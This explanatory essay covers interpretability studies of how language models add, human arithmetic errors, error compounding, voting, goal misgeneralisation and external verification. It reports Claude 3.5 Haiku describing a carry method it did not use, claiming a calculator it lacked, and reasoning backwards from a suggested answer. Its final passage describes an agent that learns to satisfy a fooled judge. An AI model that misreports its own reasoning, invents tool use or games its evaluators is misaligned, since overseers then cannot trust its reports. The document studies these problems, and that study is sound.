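The networks in the modular addition studies trained only on arithmetic, whereas a large language model picks up ordinary addition while learning to predict text. It can answer "36 + 59 =" in a single *forward pass*, one run through its layers that produces the next token. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 examined the internal computations of models that answered this way, without written working, and described their findings in quite different terms.

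### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They focused on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and used only problems that the model answered correctly.

The researchers ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the output of one part with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if this sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. A few attention units copied the numbers and the operation to the last position. The 16 later layers then built up the answer there, and about 200 hidden units in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

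Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. Each raised the score of the right answer only slightly, but together they usually put it ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the sums.

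When they replaced everything except the parts they had identified with its average output, the right answer kept 96% of its score. They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one pattern, though a 60% overlap was enough to count as a match. Removing all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

The wrong answers are harder to explain. More units applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that it fails when too few units apply. The units that applied to the problems it got wrong gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

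### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Each model represented the numbers roughly along a line and also around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

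The researchers propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum ends in 95 |

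The answers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, but they are far apart on the line.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and inserted a representation of the original number. Inserting GPT-J's real internal state for that number raised the original answer's score by up to 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix, which uses only nine quantities, raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

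They also replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important hidden units with formulas based on the helix, which preserved about 75% of the units' performance. But they couldn't isolate the central step, in which the model turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. The sum's helix also explained less of what happened in Llama3.1-8B, which was by far the most accurate of the three models.

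### Rough size and last digit

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using millions of *features*, which are easier to interpret than hidden units because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They plotted how the relevant features responded to all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then followed how those features affected one another in 36 + 59.

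The model used two paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, which activated one for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

The estimate of 92 is wrong, but close enough to give the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the model picks the one nearest to its estimate, it gets 95 from any estimate less than 5 away. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

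The tens digits alone don't give a precise enough estimate. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98, which leaves both 85 and 95 possible. The estimate must therefore also depend partly on the last digits, and this replaces the carry.

The model needs features for pairs of digits because a single hidden unit can't respond only to one particular sum, such as 5. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each number and becomes active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions together are positive. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals is also positive, and the unit is active for a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

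When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. This doesn't rule out carrying, because a column adder given two 9s in the ones column would also answer 98. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6.

Suppressing the last-digit path left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the estimate did not change the last digit. This is better evidence against carrying, because in column addition the tens digit depends on the ones. A sharper test would replace the pair 6 and 9 with 1 and 3. A column adder would no longer carry and would answer 84, while two separate paths should give 94, the number ending in 4 nearest to 92.

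Lindsey and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain. Their imitation of the model's layers had an error of about 22%, and their method doesn't explain the model's attention patterns.

### One mechanism or three?

The studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues classify a hidden unit that is active when the answer ends in 5 as a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle of ten. In Claude, a similar feature is part of the last-digit path. The unit that is active for results between 150 and 180 likewise provides a rough size.

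The helix also shows why a rough size might be enough. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of ten, so an error of less than 18° doesn't change the last digit. They are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, but once the last digit is known, the remaining candidates are ten numbers apart, or 36°, so an error of less than 18° on this circle still gives the right number.

A line representing numbers without circles would have to be much more precise to support accurate addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a nearly perfect line to GPT-J's representations (R² = 0.997). For sums below 100, adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

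GPT-J's mistakes fit this account too. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 74% were exactly 10 too high or too low, as happens when the last digit is right but the estimate of the sum's size is off by a little more than 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries caused the answers that were 10 too low and found no evidence that they did. They think the errors arise when the model converts the helix into an answer.

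Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of a looser collection of heuristics. Claude has some features that waves can't describe, such as one for numbers starting with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

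Rotation would be a rule for addition if a model carried it out exactly and for numbers of any size. GPT-J does neither, since it gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong and its representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. It seems to approximate addition by combining simpler parts, some of which can be exact, such as finding the last digit of 6 + 9.

The parts are also more general than a table of sums. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 was active in astronomical tables and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model could find the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

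Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a similar overlap in three Llama 3 models. The same small group of hidden units contributed to sums written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code that the models had to complete without running. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared units' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

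This suggests the models did not use a separate mechanism for each format. But a simple classifier can already read the answer from the layers the researchers altered, so the copied activity may have contained the finished answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the failed attempts went wrong.

### The method the model reported

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But when they traced how the model had produced 95, they found the same two paths as before.

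They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, regardless of how it computed them.

The reported method is correct and gives 95, so comparing it with the model's answer can't reveal that the model used a different one. The same problem affects the rules models stated on ConceptARC, even though those rules nearly always described the grids the models produced. A stated rule is good evidence that a model can describe the rule, but weaker evidence that the model used it.

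One sum in one model doesn't show how common such mismatches are. Claude also gave its explanation after the answer, when the explanation could no longer affect the result. If a model writes out a method first, that text can influence the answer.

### Adding three ten-digit numbers

Nikankin and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before writing the digits that produce it.

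A shorter sum shows what this involves. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the ones digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, the last two columns contribute

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The whole-number part, 1, is the carry, so the answer starts with 5 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues call the full value, 1.51, the *carry potential*. They found that Qwen's internal state changed smoothly with this quantity instead of jumping between carries of 0, 1 and 2.

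They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds down. The best fit to its mistakes had a typical error of 0.05. If the true value is 1.51, an error would have to be almost ten times that large to change the carry. At 1.98, an overestimate of 0.02 is enough, so the model should get the carry wrong about a third of the time. The model's off-by-one mistakes did cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and the fitted curve explained 80% of the variation in how often they occurred.

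The researchers also altered the model's internal state directly. In the case they examined, pushing the state toward a higher carry changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the state was already near a threshold. So Qwen seems to have an internal variable for the carry, although its value is noisy rather than a definite 0, 1 or 2.

That noise causes many of its mistakes. Qwen got 86.3% of digits right. When Wen and colleagues read the column's sum from Qwen's internal state and supplied the true carry, accuracy rose to 96.0%. When they instead supplied the true column sum and used Qwen's own estimate of the carry, it rose only to 90.5%. Like Claude with 36 + 59, Qwen combines a fairly exact digit with a rough estimate of size. But the researchers relied mostly on classifiers that read the final layer, so they didn't trace how Qwen computes the digit or the estimate.

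Different training can produce a more definite carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the spaces to hold the carries. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the findings on large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

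### Written working and calculators

A language model can also keep the carry in its written working. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1", later forward passes can use the 1 in the tens column. The model then handles one column at a time, like the three-unit column adder, so no single forward pass has to do the whole addition.

But written working doesn't always produce the answer that follows it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as its working showed, and always got 8 for that step. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed. When the prompt suggested a final answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose its intermediate step, so changing the suggestion changed the working.

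One could test written addition in a similar way, by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" in the model's working for 36 + 59 and letting it continue. If the model uses the written carry, it should answer 85. If it still answers 95, it may have computed the sum some other way, or it may have corrected the mistake. The text it writes next could help distinguish these.

When a model uses a calculator or a programming language, other software does the adding. For example, a model can write "print(36 + 59)" and have Python run it. Python can exactly add whole numbers of any length that fits in the computer's memory, so the model and Python together can apply the rule to much longer numbers than the model can add alone. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for addition and copy both numbers correctly, and it can make copying mistakes when they are hundreds of digits long. A perfect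 score with Python is evidence that the model can do these two things, but not that it can add.

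## When is a good approximation enough?

Python can add exactly because addition has an exact rule. Many tasks people give to neural networks have no such rule. Nobody can write down a formula for whether an email is rude or a photo shows a cow, so engineers judge a network on these tasks by how often it agrees with people.

Even when there is a rule, an approximation can be accurate for all the inputs people use. The ten-unit network for x² is badly wrong at x = 10, but that doesn't matter to someone whose inputs are always between 0 and 1.

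People don't follow exact rules reliably either, so it may seem unfair to demand this of a network.

### Slips in rules that people know

The psychologist Gary Lupyan reported in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, even with no time limit and even when they can correctly state the rule for odd numbers. Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, and this seems to influence people who know that only the last digit counts. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes a similar result. When a prize draw was open only to grandmothers, all with the same chance of winning, people tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one. Lupyan concluded that the procedures in people's heads "only approximate rule-based classification".

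Arithmetic slips are common too. Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, had 300 university students add eight numbers in their heads as they appeared on a screen:

1,000 + 40 + 1,000 + 30 + 1,000 + 20 + 1,000 + 10

Only 23% of the students gave the right answer, 4,100, while 61% answered 5,000. The thousands had gone up repeatedly, and those who answered 5,000 apparently continued the pattern. People also make mistakes on single-digit problems. A formula in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, a large study of simple sums and multiplications, puts the error rate for 7 + 8 at about 5.6%. When adults get a multiplication wrong, according to *Language does arithmetic*, they usually give another answer from the same times table, such as 24 for 3 × 6. They seem more likely to have recalled the wrong answer than to have miscalculated.

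### Holding models to human methods

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often apply the distinction between performance and competence unfairly. When people fail a test, researchers look for something that might have hidden their ability, but when a language model fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the related mistake of comparing models with an inflated picture of what people can do.

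Millière and Rathkopf give an example from grammar. If researchers ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, it may choose wrongly. But the same model may give the correct sentence a higher probability when it processes the two without being asked to judge them. The question tests the ability to judge grammar explicitly as well as to track it. A second mechanism can also interfere with a good one, as when memorised answers hid the circular method in the modular addition networks.

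They also criticize the assumption that a model can't be competent if its method differs from ours, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, whether or not people use that algorithm. The clock method is a real example, since it gets every modular sum right without carrying.

This doesn't make the right rule unnecessary. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums that weren't in the table. They want a general method and object only to the demand that it be human.

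### Do people catch their own mistakes?

A defender of rules can reply that people can correct their slips, whereas a system without the rule has nothing to check its answers against. Someone who calls 798 odd, for example, can look again, remember that only the last digit counts, and change the answer.

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's studies of a well-known puzzle are a good test of this reply. In the puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone who can add can find the mistake, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

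A hint that 10 cents was wrong raised the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points, but many people still failed. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes another experiment, with prices 100 times as high. Most people answered that the bat cost $100 and the ball $10. When the researchers asked whether these prices differed by $100, three-quarters tried to argue that they did. Hardly anyone made this mistake when the researchers had supplied the two prices. So people could do the subtraction, but most got it wrong when it contradicted their own answer.

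Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) quotes a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle that includes the sentence "The answer is $5." *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reports that 23% of people still got it wrong. Some of them probably weren't reading, so this is weaker evidence about how people reason.

Extra time didn't help much either. Among Giannouli's students who saw all the numbers in black, 33% of those who had 15 seconds per number got the sum right, compared with 28% of those who had 2 seconds. Other groups saw the thousands in red, and she found no significant difference between any of the groups. Teaching seems to work better. In *Debiasing System 1* (2022), Boissin, Caparos and colleagues note that short training in the logic behind a problem can improve people's answers.

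So the reply is only partly right. Knowing a rule lets people correct their mistakes, but they often don't unless prompted. Much of their reliability comes from writing out their work and from colleagues and machines. Lupyan himself points out that people who can't follow rules perfectly have built computers that can. A fair comparison would therefore give the model and the person the same tools and checks.

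### Errors over many steps

A small error rate matters much more in a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step it is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without an error falls to s. If each step is right with probability p, the length is

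H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points on a single-step test therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

The formula treats each step as simply right or wrong. When a step outputs a number that is slightly off, the error can also grow as later steps use it. Rocha and colleagues give a limit on this growth. Let ε_k be the largest error that stage k adds, and let L_k be the most by which stage k can multiply a difference between two inputs. After n stages, the total error is at most

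ε₁·L₂L₃…L_n + ε₂·L₃…L_n + … + ε_n.

Each stage's error passes through all the later stages, which can magnify or shrink it. Suppose there are 20 stages and each adds an error of at most 0.0001. If every stage halves the error it receives, the total stays below 0.0002. If every stage passes the error on unchanged, the total can reach 0.002, and if every stage doubles it, the total can reach about 105. An exact stage adds no error, but it can still magnify errors from earlier stages.

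This is a limit on the worst case, and in practice some errors cancel. Rounding can also stop errors from growing. If every correct intermediate result is a whole number and each stage's output is off by less than 0.5, rounding after each stage removes the error. An approximate adder then works as well as an exact one, even in a long calculation. But if it is off by 0.6 even once, rounding turns that into an error of 1, which later rounding won't remove.

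Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a long task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without writing out its working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

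The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so their errors weren't independent. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The models made more mistakes on turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals, even though a turn counted as right if the model added correctly to a wrong total. Larger models had the same problem, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not.

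Reasoning also let models handle far more steps at once. GPT-5 could add up a list of 2,176 words in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The researchers caution that a model could in theory do parts of this sum in parallel, so it may not have worked through the list step by step.

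### Repairing errors along the way

Both formulas assume that errors are never corrected. Asking the models to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Voting at every step can work much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system generated several answers for each move and accepted one only after it had won enough votes.

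Suppose each attempt at a move is right 99.9% of the time and attempts are independent. Without voting, the chance of getting all million moves right is practically zero. If the first move to get three votes wins, a wrong move can win only if at least three of the first five attempts are wrong, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. The chance of getting all million moves right is then 99%.

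Voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. A few moves in the million-step run took noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that some steps were harder for the model. Voting also requires a task that breaks into short steps whose answers a program can compare. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final total helped only slightly.

### An agent that runs past the coin

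Voting doesn't help when every attempt follows the same wrong rule, and people may not notice it until conditions change. Researchers have studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

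In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Here, the agent's training had given exactly the same reward for "get the coin" and "go right". An agent that became clumsy in new levels would be easier to notice, and might do less harm, than one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

An agent's score alone may not show whether it learned the right rule. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and ran on past it.

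More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

If the revealing levels are too rare, though, ordinary training does little to favour the right goal, just as a few photos of cows on sand did little to correct the classifier that relied on backgrounds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training to minimise the largest expected *regret*, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. A rare kind of level then matters if the agent does badly on it. The paper proves that this protects against learning the wrong goal in the situations it studies, but the training method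 still has to be able to produce levels that separate the two goals.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they could predict which goal an agent would pursue. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, then had them choose between two objects at a time, many of them unfamiliar. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. These predictions were right for about 90% of new pairs. So the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although training hadn't determined them.

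Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in one maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that agents kept preferences from a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. Encouragingly, they could partly predict an agent's choices from its training history, but only for small agents in simple mazes.

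### Checking the answer from outside

If someone can check every answer before using it, the network's mechanism matters much less. It may be hard to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. A program with a real map of Manhattan could reject every illegal turn that the taxi transformers produced.

Mathematical proofs can be checked especially reliably. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is formal code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, whether a mathematician, a language model or a random process produced the proof.

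A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. For example, Lean could verify that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who overlooked the limit on n might think Lean had verified that the formula gives a prime for every whole number, which it doesn't.

A reliable check also makes an unreliable model more useful. If a model proves a theorem in 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten succeeds, and the check shows which proofs are correct. But a verified answer doesn't guarantee that the model's next answer will be right.

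Many tasks lack such a check when someone needs the answer. A forecast can be checked only after the event. Checking a summary of a long report properly means reading the report, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The only standard for whether an email is rude is what other people think of it.

Human judgment is a weaker check than a kernel, partly because a model can learn to satisfy the judge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained only on correct labels might learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These two goals lead to the same answers in training but can lead to different ones on code designed to mislead. If the agent has learned to predict the engineer's label, an engineer fooled by the code will approve its wrong answer.
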